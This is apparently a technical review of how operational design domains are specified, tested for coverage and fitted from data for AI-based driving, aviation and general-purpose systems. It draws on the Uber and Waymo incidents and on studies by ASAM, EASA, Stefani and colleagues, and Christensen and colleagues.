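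Uber limited tests in the Tempe area to 45 mph and to urban and rural roads, excluding highways. It also excluded heavy rain, snowfall and accumulated snow, but set no restriction on lighting. The system could be switched on only along routes that Uber had already mapped. On the night of the crash, the car was within all of these limits. It was on a mapped route, on a dry road with street lighting, and had been travelling at just under 45 mph.

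The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between not moving and along the next lane |
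| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It had an "other" class for unknown objects, much as Connected Places Catapult later recommended for taxonomies, but it treated these objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

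The NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from their observed movement and only while it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It did not treat crossing there as a possible goal. Uber left jaywalkers out of the design even though it had a word for them and trained its operators to expect them. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers during tests.

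The technical fault therefore lay mainly in classification and behaviour prediction, and the braking design made the outcome worse. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The specification was also less directly at fault, because Uber's engineers had not designed for jaywalkers and the written limits therefore described a larger domain than the actual ODD.

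Adding "no jaywalkers" to the limits would have corrected the description, but no car could have stayed within them. Connected Places Catapult suggests that an ODD should contain only conditions that a vehicle can predict before it commits to entering them. It may be reasonable to exclude cyclists on roads with restricted access, but not overtaking drivers on a multi-lane highway, because someone could overtake at any moment. Jaywalking on a city street is just as unpredictable. Still, if Uber had written the exclusion down, anyone comparing it with the operators' experience would have seen that the Tempe routes were outside the ODD.

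Uber changed the software instead. The new version allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time.

Ryan and McDermid cite the crash to argue that tightening a human-written domain will "at best" close a few more gaps, and may give engineers false confidence. They propose investigating which inputs the trained model can handle, though they are unsure how feasible this is. The repeated changes of classification support their argument, because nothing in Uber's limits would have led anyone to expect trouble with a person pushing a bicycle. The missing jaywalking goal is weaker support, because it was an ordinary gap that people could identify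 and that Uber filled.

### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo's driverless taxis have had trouble with construction zones, a condition that specifications such as the one for DRIVE PILOT mention by name.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the construction zone incident involved no injuries or collisions.

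The best evidence about causes comes from earlier incidents of the same kind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in July, covers 3,871 vehicles. Six times in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

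Those are faults of detection and behaviour. The filing does not state whether construction zones were inside Waymo's ODD, but in either case the cars should have recognised them, and then either driven accordingly or stayed out. Mentioning construction zones in the specification would not have helped a car that failed to recognise one.

The cause of the November incidents is less certain. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, they happened after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. The department will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. That condition again suggests a problem with detection and behaviour, but it is not a finding about the cause. The traffic-holding manoeuvre is a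 more plausible example of a missing attribute, since a taxonomy could easily include police cars but not their use to hold traffic.

Narrowing the ODD can be a useful stopgap even when the fault lies elsewhere. Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of spring incidents, and the California ban has a similar effect. A car can identify a freeway from its map far more reliably than it can recognise a line of cones, so the restriction replaces a condition the car cannot check well with one it can. However, it also excludes many miles of freeway with no construction.

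This works only if the substitute condition covers the danger. In a separate recall over flooded roads, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather limits and update the cars' maps, according to NHTSA. All affected cars had the update by 20 April 2026, but CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. Weather is an imperfect substitute for flooding because a street can stay under water after the rain stops.

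### General-purpose models

A specification for driving can at least start from published taxonomies of conditions, but there is no agreed list for a general-purpose AI model, such as a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that auditors mostly assess a model's general properties without considering where people will use it, and that the number of possible uses then makes its risks impossible to evaluate. She notes that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. She therefore proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended application, using an ODD taxonomy with five main categories.

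| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Application or domain | Law, human health, journalism |
| Users and agents | End users, people whose data the model uses, people who label data |
| Vector (where in the system a hazard arises or spreads) | Training data, source code, user interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race |
| Assets | Computing power, data, money |

An assessor chooses an application, works through the other categories and records the hazards that arise from their combinations. One of Khlaaf's examples is a skin cancer classifier, for which the application is human health. The training data do not properly represent some groups of patients, so the classifier may miss cancers on non-white skin. The assessor records end users, training data and race in the corresponding fields, then rates the severity and likelihood of the harm.

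The taxonomy lists 16 roles for users and agents, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets. That makes 16 × 19 × 7 = 2,128 combinations for a single application, before the assessor considers any vectors. Most will be irrelevant, but the assessor has to decide which ones.

Khlaaf presents the categories as a baseline for others to extend and acknowledges that they overlap. For example, "data" appears both as a vector and as an asset. She leaves estimating the likelihood of each harm to later work, and advises against relying on hazard analysis alone.

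A more basic limitation is that the taxonomy does not set boundaries. Assets and protected characteristics mostly describe what a system might harm, whereas rainfall and road type describe the conditions in which a car may drive. In the skin cancer example, the completed table identifies a danger but does not specify whether patients with darker skin are inside the ODD. The developer needs more training images of these patients if they are inside it, and the hospital needs another way to examine them if they are not. The table also records race, but the image is affected by skin tone, which varies widely within any racial group.

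The choice of application does not limit what people type. A pupil using a school's homework chatbot may ask it about chest pain, which is a question about human health even though the application is education. To enforce a restrictive default, the school would need a monitor that detects such questions however the pupil words them, including when they look like biology homework.

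## How detailed a specification should be

Specifications can describe the same condition at very different levels of detail. One might exclude "heavy rain", while another limits the rainfall rate in millimetres per hour and the size of the drops. More detail leaves less room for interpretation but gives engineers more combinations of conditions to test.

### Coarse and fine wording

The restriction "no heavy rain" would fit in a driver's manual, but it leaves open how much rain is heavy, so a manufacturer and a regulator could both accept it and still disagree about whether it rules out driving on a particular afternoon. Defining the term with measurements can settle such cases. One example in ASAM's concept paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm per hour with drops larger than 1 mm. Another defines light rain as less than 5 mm per hour with drops smaller than 1 mm.

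Engineers can reproduce such values in a simulator, look for them in recorded data, and find mistakes in them. For example, rain of 6 mm per hour with 0.8 mm drops is neither heavy nor light under these two definitions, so a specification that bans only heavy rain allows it, and one that allows only light rain excludes it. The condition on drop size also weakens the ban, because rain counts as heavy only if it exceeds both limits, so a cloudburst with small enough drops would be inside the ODD.

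A precise number can also be wrong. ASAM's example of a "too cold" condition gives the limit as 20 °C in the explanation and in one version of the code, but as −20 °C in the other version.

Detailed statements take more work because somebody has to measure every quantity they mention, both in the test data and in the moving car. An ordinary camera, for example, does not measure drop size. ASAM therefore wants to keep attributes such as rain, which are either part of an ODD or not, separate from parameters such as rainfall rate, which have units. An author can then use a word like "rain" in a readable statement and define it by measurements elsewhere.

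Some schemes are much coarser than "no heavy rain". Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, grade whole environments from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging), using criteria such as lighting, weather and geography. A limit of "grade C or better" would be easy to communicate, but an engineer could not work out from it whether to collect images of fog or of mountains. The engineer would need something like their five-level taxonomy of road conditions, which starts with broad classes such as weather and continues with attributes such as haze and sun angle.

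### How statements pass down a hierarchy

In a hierarchical taxonomy, one coarse statement can replace many fine ones. In ASAM's example, a ban on junctions also applies to every type of junction listed below it, such as T-junctions. Specification writers also need to be able to make exceptions, such as "rural roads except motorways". Connected Places Catapult points out that without exceptions, all but the simplest specifications would have to list every item at the bottom of the hierarchy.

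This inheritance is valid only if each item is a type of the item above it. Every T-junction is a junction, so whatever holds for all junctions holds for T-junctions. But a taxonomy might list lane markings under roads because roads have them, and a statement about roads does not automatically apply to lane markings. ASAM found that most existing taxonomies mix such relationships and proposes using "is a type of" throughout.

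The result also depends on where the taxonomy puts each item. ASAM's sample lists drizzle under particulates, along with haze and volcanic ash, rather than under rainfall. A ban on rainfall would therefore not cover drizzle, though most readers would assume it did.

Coarse permissions are riskier than coarse bans, because permitting all junctions also permits types that nobody considered. A restrictive default does not prevent this, since permitting rainfall also permits any type of rainfall that someone later adds to the taxonomy.

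### Mixing levels in one specification

Mixing coarse and fine statements can make a specification look more exact than it is. In another of ASAM's examples, a car may drive at up to 80 km/h, but only up to 40 km/h in heavy fog, "assuming heavy fog is well defined". If it isn't, the 40 km/h limit is exact but nobody can tell when it applies.

A coarse word may also have different definitions in different parts of a document. ASAM's list of parameters includes ranges from an industry lexicon, in which rain is moderate from 2.5 to 7.6 mm per hour and heavy above that. Rain of 6 mm per hour with 2 mm drops is moderate on this scale but heavy under the definition quoted earlier. An author who allowed moderate rain as defined by the lexicon and banned heavy rain as defined earlier would both allow and ban this rain.

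Uneven detail also distorts measures of an ODD's size. ASAM suggests dividing the number of values that a specification allows by the number of values in the taxonomy. Suppose the road types are highway, country road, city street and off road, and the specification allows the first two. The result is 2/4, or 50%. If someone splits "off road" into farm track, forest path and beach, the result falls to 2/6, or 33%, although the car can drive on the same roads as before. ASAM also allows values to be weighted by importance, which would reduce the distortion if the weights of the three new values added up to the old weight of "off road".

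### The arithmetic of detail

If a specification has n attributes with m values each, the number of combinations is mⁿ. Twenty attributes with four values each give

4²⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776

or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator that tested one combination per second would need about 35,000 years. If the author divided each attribute into five values instead of four, there would be about 95 trillion combinations, 87 times as many.

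Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, proposed covering only small groups of attributes. For groups of k attributes, the number of combinations to cover is

C(n, k) · mᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attributes from n. This grows much more slowly than mⁿ as long as k stays small.

| What the data must include | Number of cases for 20 attributes with 4 values |
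|---|---|
| Every single value | 20 × 4 = 80 |
| Every pair of values | 190 × 16 = 3,040 |
| Every triple of values | 1,140 × 64 = 72,960 |
| Every full combination | about 1.1 trillion |

(Cheng and colleagues print smaller totals for the same set-up because they count three values per attribute for the pairs and full combinations, and their figure for triples is too low even for three.)

Each scenario sets a value for all twenty attributes, so it covers 190 pairs of values. Covering all 3,040 pairs takes at least 16 scenarios. But tests that cover every pair can still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as a wet road, a low sun and worn lane markings. Covering every triple would catch that failure, but could still miss those that require four conditions.

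Cheng and colleagues also let experts give important values a higher weight, so the dataset needs more examples of them. They prove that finding the smallest sufficient set of scenarios for weighted triples is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their software instead adds scenarios step by step, choosing those that increase coverage most.

### EASA's demand for complete test data

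In aviation, covering the domain is part of the proposed route to certification. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) quotes this passage and points out that the guidance does not settle how to demonstrate the necessary level. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* also acknowledges that the guidance identifies several areas where more research is needed to find practicable ways to comply.

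Completeness and representativeness are different requirements. Data are complete if they cover all the relevant combinations of conditions, and representative if they contain those conditions in the proportions that the ODD prescribes. A dataset with one snowy landing and a million clear ones may include every kind of weather, but it is not representative of an airport in Norway. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) add in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that another EASA objective, LM-16, anticipates coverage of pairs of attributes, which is a much weaker requirement than covering every combination.

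EASA and Collins Aerospace had already tried out a completeness check in *IPC Project ForMuLA*, which studied how formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving properties of software) could support the certification of machine learning. According to Cofer (2023), the project's industrial example was a model that estimates a component's remaining useful life.

The ForMuLA check divides the ODD into subspaces and requires enough examples in each. Stefani and colleagues consider it the closest existing check to their own, but note that the project applied it only to combinations of mission pattern and operating environment. The engineers judged the result by looking at a plot instead of calculating a score. The report also does not specify how small the subspaces should be, so almost any dataset could pass if the division were coarse enough.

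### Stefani and colleagues' method

Stefani and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure with five steps.

1. **Group parameters.** Engineers combine parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then check, for example by temporarily dividing the groups more finely, that this has not hidden a difference that matters for safety.
2. **Analyse dependencies.** Some relationships follow exactly from physics, such as how far an aircraft can climb in a given time. Others are statistical, and engineers have to estimate them from data. Probability models can describe the statistical ones, but an unlikely combination is still a combination, so these models do not shorten the list if the tests have to cover everything.
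3. **Remove combinations.** Engineers delete those that are physically impossible or not critical for safety. They may delete merely improbable ones only if the certification authority agrees.
4. **Divide the rest into bins.** Each parameter's range becomes a finite number of intervals, which should be narrower where a parameter matters more for safety.
5. **Test coverage.** A combination of bins counts as covered if at least one recorded data point falls inside it.

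Let B be the set of combinations that remain after these reductions. Coverage is then

r = (number of combinations in B with at least one data point) / (number of combinations in B)

and the method requires r = 1. If some combinations are empty, the software lists them, engineers turn them into new scenarios, and the process repeats. The method applies only to parameters that engineers can place on a scale. Time of day qualifies because they can convert it to brightness, but a purely categorical attribute needs separate treatment.

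### The collision-avoidance example

The example is VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its ODD has five variables.

| Variable | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude of the intruder relative to the aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft's own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
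| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | 9 possible values | 9 | 1 |

Multiplying the bin counts confirms the paper's totals of 55,296,000 combinations before simplification (100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9) and 192,000 after it (100 × 32 × 60). The constraints in step 3 then leave 76,416. The abstract reports this last reduction, of 60.2%, but the simplification had already removed 99.7% of the original combinations.

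That simplification is harder to justify than it looks from the numbers. The intruder's vertical speed has one bin because the intruder flew level in every recorded scenario, so the tests cover only level intruders, although the table still lists the full range of vertical speeds. Stefani and colleagues explain that the previous advice has one bin because it keeps the system's advice consistent over time and does not describe the positions of the aircraft. But the previous advice is also an input that can change the system's next advice, and after the simplification, a data point with one of its nine values counts as covering all nine.

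The constraints themselves come from simple physics. A near collision requires the aircraft to be within 100 ft of each other vertically at closest approach. If the intruder flies level, the aircraft can close the gap by at most 3,200 ft per minute, so with τ seconds left a near collision is possible only from a vertical distance of up to

h_max(τ) = min(1500, 100 + 3200τ/60) feet

From about 26 seconds on, this includes the full altitude range. The other constraint removes encounters where the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, for instance when the aircraft is below the intruder and descending.

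The reduction discards some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues call it conservative and conclude that it discards none. Applying both rules to the midpoint of every bin gives exactly 76,416 combinations, which suggests that their software tests midpoints. But a bin whose midpoint is just outside the limit can contain situations inside it. For example, the combination of 120 to 150 ft and 0 to 1 second is dropped because its midpoint is 135 ft at 0.5 seconds, where the limit is 127 ft. Yet an aircraft 125 ft below the intruder that climbs at full speed for 0.9 seconds ends up only 77 ft away. An easy fix is to keep every combination that touches the permitted region, which would add only about 1,100.

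The rule about aircraft moving apart causes a bigger problem. Suppose an aircraft is 50 ft below the intruder and descending at 100 ft per minute, six seconds before closest approach. It is moving away, but at closest approach it will be only 60 ft below, well within the 100 ft that defines a near collision. The pilot needs good advice in this situation, but the method does not require testing it. Engineers could correct the rule by removing a diverging encounter only if the distance at closest approach will be safe.

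### The coverage they found

The researchers had 1.97 million recorded states from earlier simulations. These filled 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained after the constraints were applied (2.62%). Coverage fell because the constraints removed more than two thirds of the filled combinations. This is probably because many of the recordings show aircraft that had already started to avoid each other.

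Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because nobody had designed the simulations to cover the ODD. The useful result is the list of 74,415 missing combinations, from which engineers can choose what to simulate next.

In their second paper, Stefani and colleagues counted bins for one variable at a time, with somewhat different ranges and bin sizes. Data from the same series of experiments filled about 90% of the bins for relative altitude, 64% for the aircraft's own vertical speed and 100% for time. A dataset can therefore look nearly complete when engineers check each attribute separately and still miss almost every combination. Requiring data for every pair of bins from two different variables would be a compromise. With the bins in the table, the three remaining variables have 100 × 32 + 100 × 60 + 32 × 60 = 11,120 such pairs, which 6,000 well-chosen data points could cover.

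### Small sub-domains

Engineers do not have to describe the whole ODD at the same level of detail. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, proposed dividing it into micro-ODDs, small sub-domains with strict limits, and proving safety separately in each. Their example is the distance that a car should keep from the car in front. If both travel at speed v, the required distance is

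d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

where ρ is the following car's reaction time, a its acceleration during that time, b its weakest braking and B the leading car's strongest braking. (They add a further formula for a following car that brakes better than the one in front.)

One calculation of the safe following distance assumes that both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). In the worst case, where the following car is on ice and the leader can stop almost instantly, the distance is 727 m. It falls to 40.5 m if the following car brakes at no less than 0.6 g and the leader at no more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A specification with a single limit for the whole operational design domain would have to use the larger figure even on a dry summer day.

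Koopman and colleagues vary the level of detail according to what the car would do differently. They recommend splitting a sub-domain, or micro-ODD, only if the split allows a substantially shorter distance in a common situation and the car can observe which side of the split it is on. Dry, flat highways may deserve a narrow micro-ODD of their own, while one broad micro-ODD is enough for icy hills, where the car has to be very cautious anyway.

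Each proof covers its whole micro-ODD by checking a single case, because the formula requires the longest distance when the following car's brakes are weakest and the leading car's are strongest. But the proof applies only if the car selects the right micro-ODD. If it misclassifies ice as dry road, it will keep the wrong distance.

In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) tested small sub-domains instead of proving them safe. They simulated a locomotive on one route in a railway yard near Munich, in clear weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., and divided the route into four sections. To avoid listing every possible obstacle, they used cubes with edges from 0.5 m to 3 m. The smallest cube represented the smallest object the locomotive has to detect, and the largest was roughly the size of a freight wagon.

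In 56 test runs, the locomotive detected small cubes but missed large ones. Detection became intermittent as the cubes' edges approached 2 m and failed at 2.5 m and above. The failure came from the default settings of the algorithm that groups laser measurements into objects, not from a neural network. The locomotive also stopped for cubes on a neighbouring track, because its digital map described 1.5 km of track with only 27 points and placed the curves inaccurately.

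### What a filled bin shows

The cubes illustrate the main objection to measuring coverage with bins. Suppose an engineer had used a single bin for obstacles from 0.5 to 3 m and tested it successfully with a 1 m cube. The bin would count as covered, but the locomotive would still run into a wagon. Most people would expect the largest obstacle to be the easiest to detect, so they would see little reason to put large obstacles in a separate bin.

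Stefani and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using a model from software testing. A test finds a fault only if it runs the faulty part of the program, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Filling a bin meets only the first of these conditions. They reply that coverage is "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. It shows that engineers have tested a region, but they need other evidence that the model behaves correctly there. Stefani and colleagues suggest introducing faults into the system to see whether the tests in each region detect them.

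The reply is fair, but a single point per bin is very weak evidence. Suppose engineers test n randomly chosen points in a bin and the model handles all of them correctly. With 95% confidence, its failure rate in that bin is then no higher than

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With one point, this limit is 95%, which is almost no information. With ten points, which ASAM gives as a possible minimum per bin, it is 26%. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 points per combination, or about 23 million for the 76,416 combinations in the aircraft example. The points also have to be independent, which successive moments of one simulated flight are not.

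Narrower bins would reduce the variation within each bin but increase the number of points needed. They would not remove variation that the attributes don't describe, such as the image noise that made the runway detector fail. Stefani and colleagues recommend narrower bins where a parameter is more critical, though in the example they kept the width constant for each variable. They also acknowledge that treating all bins equally can direct testing towards situations that hardly ever occur. Engineers could instead test common situations more often, but they would have less evidence about rare ones, including some of the most dangerous.

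## Fitting the domain to data

Stefani and colleagues used recorded flights to measure how much of a written domain their tests covered. Engineers can also infer the domain from such recordings. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers mostly use machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, so they let the model learn from examples. Those examples might also define the domain.

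### Boxes, hulls and polytopes

The simplest method takes the lowest and highest recorded values of each attribute and allows everything in between. With two attributes, this draws a rectangle around the data.

Suppose a test car drives at every speed up to 120 km/h in clear air, but never faster than 30 km/h in fog. If speed is plotted on the horizontal axis and fog density, from 0 to 10, on the vertical axis, the recordings form an L, with a long strip along the bottom and a block up the left side. The rectangle around them also includes the top right corner, which is 120 km/h in the densest fog.

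A convex hull is a tighter fit: the smallest region that contains all the data and every straight line between two of its points, like an elastic band stretched around pins on a board. Here its edge runs straight from 120 km/h in clear air to 30 km/h in the densest fog, so it excludes driving at 120 km/h in such fog. But it still includes the midpoint of that edge, 75 km/h in fog of density 5, which the car never attempted either.

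A polytope is a region with flat sides, which engineers can write as a list of linear inequalities. The slanted side of this hull, for example, is

speed + 9 × fog density ≤ 120

Shakeri's grammar cannot express this limit because it applies to two attributes together. A union of two polytopes, one for clear air and one for speeds up to 30 km/h, can describe the L exactly. But somebody has to decide how many polytopes to use, and a curved boundary needs many.

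With many attributes, hulls have the opposite problem and exclude almost everything. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points scattered evenly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull of N earlier ones only if N is larger than about 2^(d/2)/d. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points. The paper also tests features that a trained neural network computes from photographs. With 10 features, 90% of new photographs were inside the hull of the training photographs, compared with 26% for 20 features and 1% for 30.

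Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, found that most test samples do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks. Both papers nevertheless conclude that being inside the hull is a poor guide to a model's accuracy, and Bonnasse-Gahot found that closeness to the training data predicts it better.

### The kernel method

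Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the whole domain from closeness. Each recorded situation becomes an anchor point, and a bell-shaped function called a kernel surrounds it. With a single attribute, the local affinity of a situation x to the anchor xᵢ is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2wᵢ²))

where wᵢ is the width of the kernel. The value is 1 at the anchor and approaches 0 far away. With several attributes, the exponent adds up one such term for each. The combined affinity is

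α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If the local affinities were probabilities of independent events, the combined affinity would be the probability that at least one happens. It therefore never exceeds 1, and every nearby anchor raises it. A situation is inside the domain if its combined affinity reaches a threshold, ζ.

If two anchors at 0 and 1 have kernels of width 0.3, each local affinity at 0.5 is exp(−0.25/0.18) ≈ 0.25, so the combined affinity there is 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44. With the same recordings, a threshold of 0.4 includes this point and joins the two anchors into one domain, while a threshold of 0.5 excludes it and leaves two separate pieces.

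Engineers may also know some situations that are definitely outside the domain. They set a maximum affinity for these points, lower than the threshold. The software finds the outside point with the highest affinity and the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, then narrows the kernel by multiplying its squared width by a fixed factor below 1. It repeats this until no outside point exceeds the maximum.

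Suppose 0.5 is such a point, the maximum is 0.1 and the factor is one half. The software shrinks the kernel at 0, then the one at 1, then the one at 0 again, and the affinity at 0.5 falls from 0.44 to 0.30, 0.12 and 0.07. The shrinking also affects permitted situations. The affinity at 0.2 drops from 0.81 to 0.41, while at 0.8 it drops only to 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the point at 0.8 stays inside and the one at 0.2 does not, although the two are mirror images. They differ only because the software breaks ties by picking the first anchor in the list.

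Christensen and colleagues prove that the shrinking always ends. In 72 synthetic set-ups, it took up to 32,551 steps and removed at most 5% of the permitted test points that had been inside the fitted domain. However, it is guaranteed to exclude only the outside points that engineers supply, so the fitted domain may still include dangerous conditions that nobody has recorded or listed.

The software calculates the widths from the spacing of the anchors. The widest kernels are √(ln N) times the median distance between nearest neighbours, and isolated anchors get narrower ones. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some permitted recordings and choose what share of such recordings the domain may wrongly exclude. With 99 recordings held back and a share of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest affinity among them. A new recording from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling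 below the threshold.

This guarantee limits how often a monitor rejects a permitted situation, but not how often it admits a forbidden one, which is the more dangerous error.

### Results on synthetic shapes

Christensen and colleagues first tested the method on regions whose true shape they knew. They drew 1,000 anchors from each region and compared how well seven methods separated points inside the region from points outside it. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect method. Precision is the share of admitted points that belong to the region, and recall is the share of the region's points that the method admits.

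| Region | Kernel method | Kernel density estimate | Gaussian mixture (a few large bell-shaped clusters) | Distance to nearest neighbours | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square cut by a line | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.817 | 0.918 | 0.901 |
| Two discs | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.972 | 0.482 |
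| Banana | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.337 | 0.821 | 0.332 |
| Five-dimensional region | 0.856 | 0.692 | 0.882 | 0.854 | 0.868 | 0.675 | 0.632 |

The kernel method scores far better than the hull on the two discs and the banana, but it does not have the best score on any shape. Its scores are within 0.002 of those for plain distance to the nearest neighbours. Christensen and colleagues, who don't claim greater accuracy, emphasise that the same data produce the same region regardless of the order in which they arrive, and that engineers can make the region exclude points known to be outside the domain. Nearest-neighbour distance does not depend on the order either, so the ability to exclude these points is the more distinctive advantage.

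On the ring, the hull scored slightly higher than the kernel method (0.898 against 0.892) on another measure, the area that the fitted and true regions share divided by the area that either covers. It did so even though it fills in the hole completely, because the hole is only a sixteenth of the disc and filling it lowers the score very little. The score would be badly misleading if the hole were the combination of conditions in which a car crashes.

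For the five-dimensional region, the results depended heavily on the threshold and the kernel widths. With a threshold of 0.5, the kernel method admitted 86% of the test points outside the true region, because many weak contributions add up. For example, 100 anchors with a local affinity of 0.05 each give a combined affinity of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. The overlap with the true region was at most 0.03 with the standard kernel widths and up to 0.59 with narrower ones. Setting the threshold from held-back recordings helps, but Christensen and colleagues leave open how the widths should depend on the number of attributes.

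### Results on aircraft data

The aviation tests used 622,110 recorded states for VerticalCAS and 385,925 for its horizontal counterpart, HCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right. Christensen and colleagues compared the fitted regions with each system's known limits at a million test points. They set thresholds that allowed 10% of recordings to be wrongly excluded. The scores were 0.992 for VerticalCAS and 0.986 for HCAS.

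Over 99% of the admitted points were within the known limits. But the regions contained only 59% of the permitted test points for VerticalCAS and 46% for HCAS, because the recorded flights did not reach large parts of the permitted domain. More data of the same kind did not increase coverage. At a much lower threshold, 5,000 randomly chosen VerticalCAS anchors covered 63% of the permitted points, the same share as all 622,110 anchors.

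The high precision can't show whether the method finds dependencies between attributes. The known domain in both cases is a set of ranges with no such dependencies, so a simple box would have been the right answer.

In a more informative experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed all VerticalCAS states in which the aircraft were within 300 ft of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. They then checked whether the fitted region still included this gap. The convex hull included 54.7% of test points from the gap. The kernel method included 4.2%, or 0.55% when the removed states served as known outside points. The gap is artificial, since a collision-avoidance system has to work in these encounters.

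Two details of the data preparation would matter in a real monitor. Bearings of 179° and −179° are only 2° apart, but the kernels compute a difference of 358°. The VerticalCAS recordings again contain only level intruders, so the researchers dropped the intruder's vertical speed from the calculation, and a climbing intruder gets the same affinity as a level one. The fitted domain in effect has a permissive default for an attribute that never varied in the data.

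### Probabilities on an ontology

By design, the kernel method does not account for how often a situation occurs. It merges repeated recordings before placing the anchors, because duplicates would distort the region. But test results depend heavily on frequency. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a model's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs on which it is wrong. Pai therefore includes a careful description of how likely the inputs are among the key requirements for defining an ODD.

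As with the hip fractures, measured accuracy depends on the mix of cases. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on a test with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be (4 × 95 + 3 × 85)/7, or 90.7%.

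Wiesbrock's solution is to take an ontology that divides the domain into classes of situations and assign each class a probability of occurring. Nobody could assign all these probabilities by hand for a real domain, so modellers specify how often each value occurs on its own, for example from weather records, and add the dependencies they know about. An algorithm then calculates a joint distribution that is consistent with both.

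Suppose it snows on 10% of days, 60% of days are warm, and it never snows on a warm day. If snow and warmth were independent, 6% of days would be both. With the dependency, the table has only one solution:

| | Cold | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 10% | 0% |
| No snow | 30% | 60% |

For looser relationships, such as temperatures that tend to peak around midday, the algorithm looks for the joint distribution that is closest to a given curve while keeping the frequencies of each variable unchanged. Modellers can add noise to loosen the relationship.

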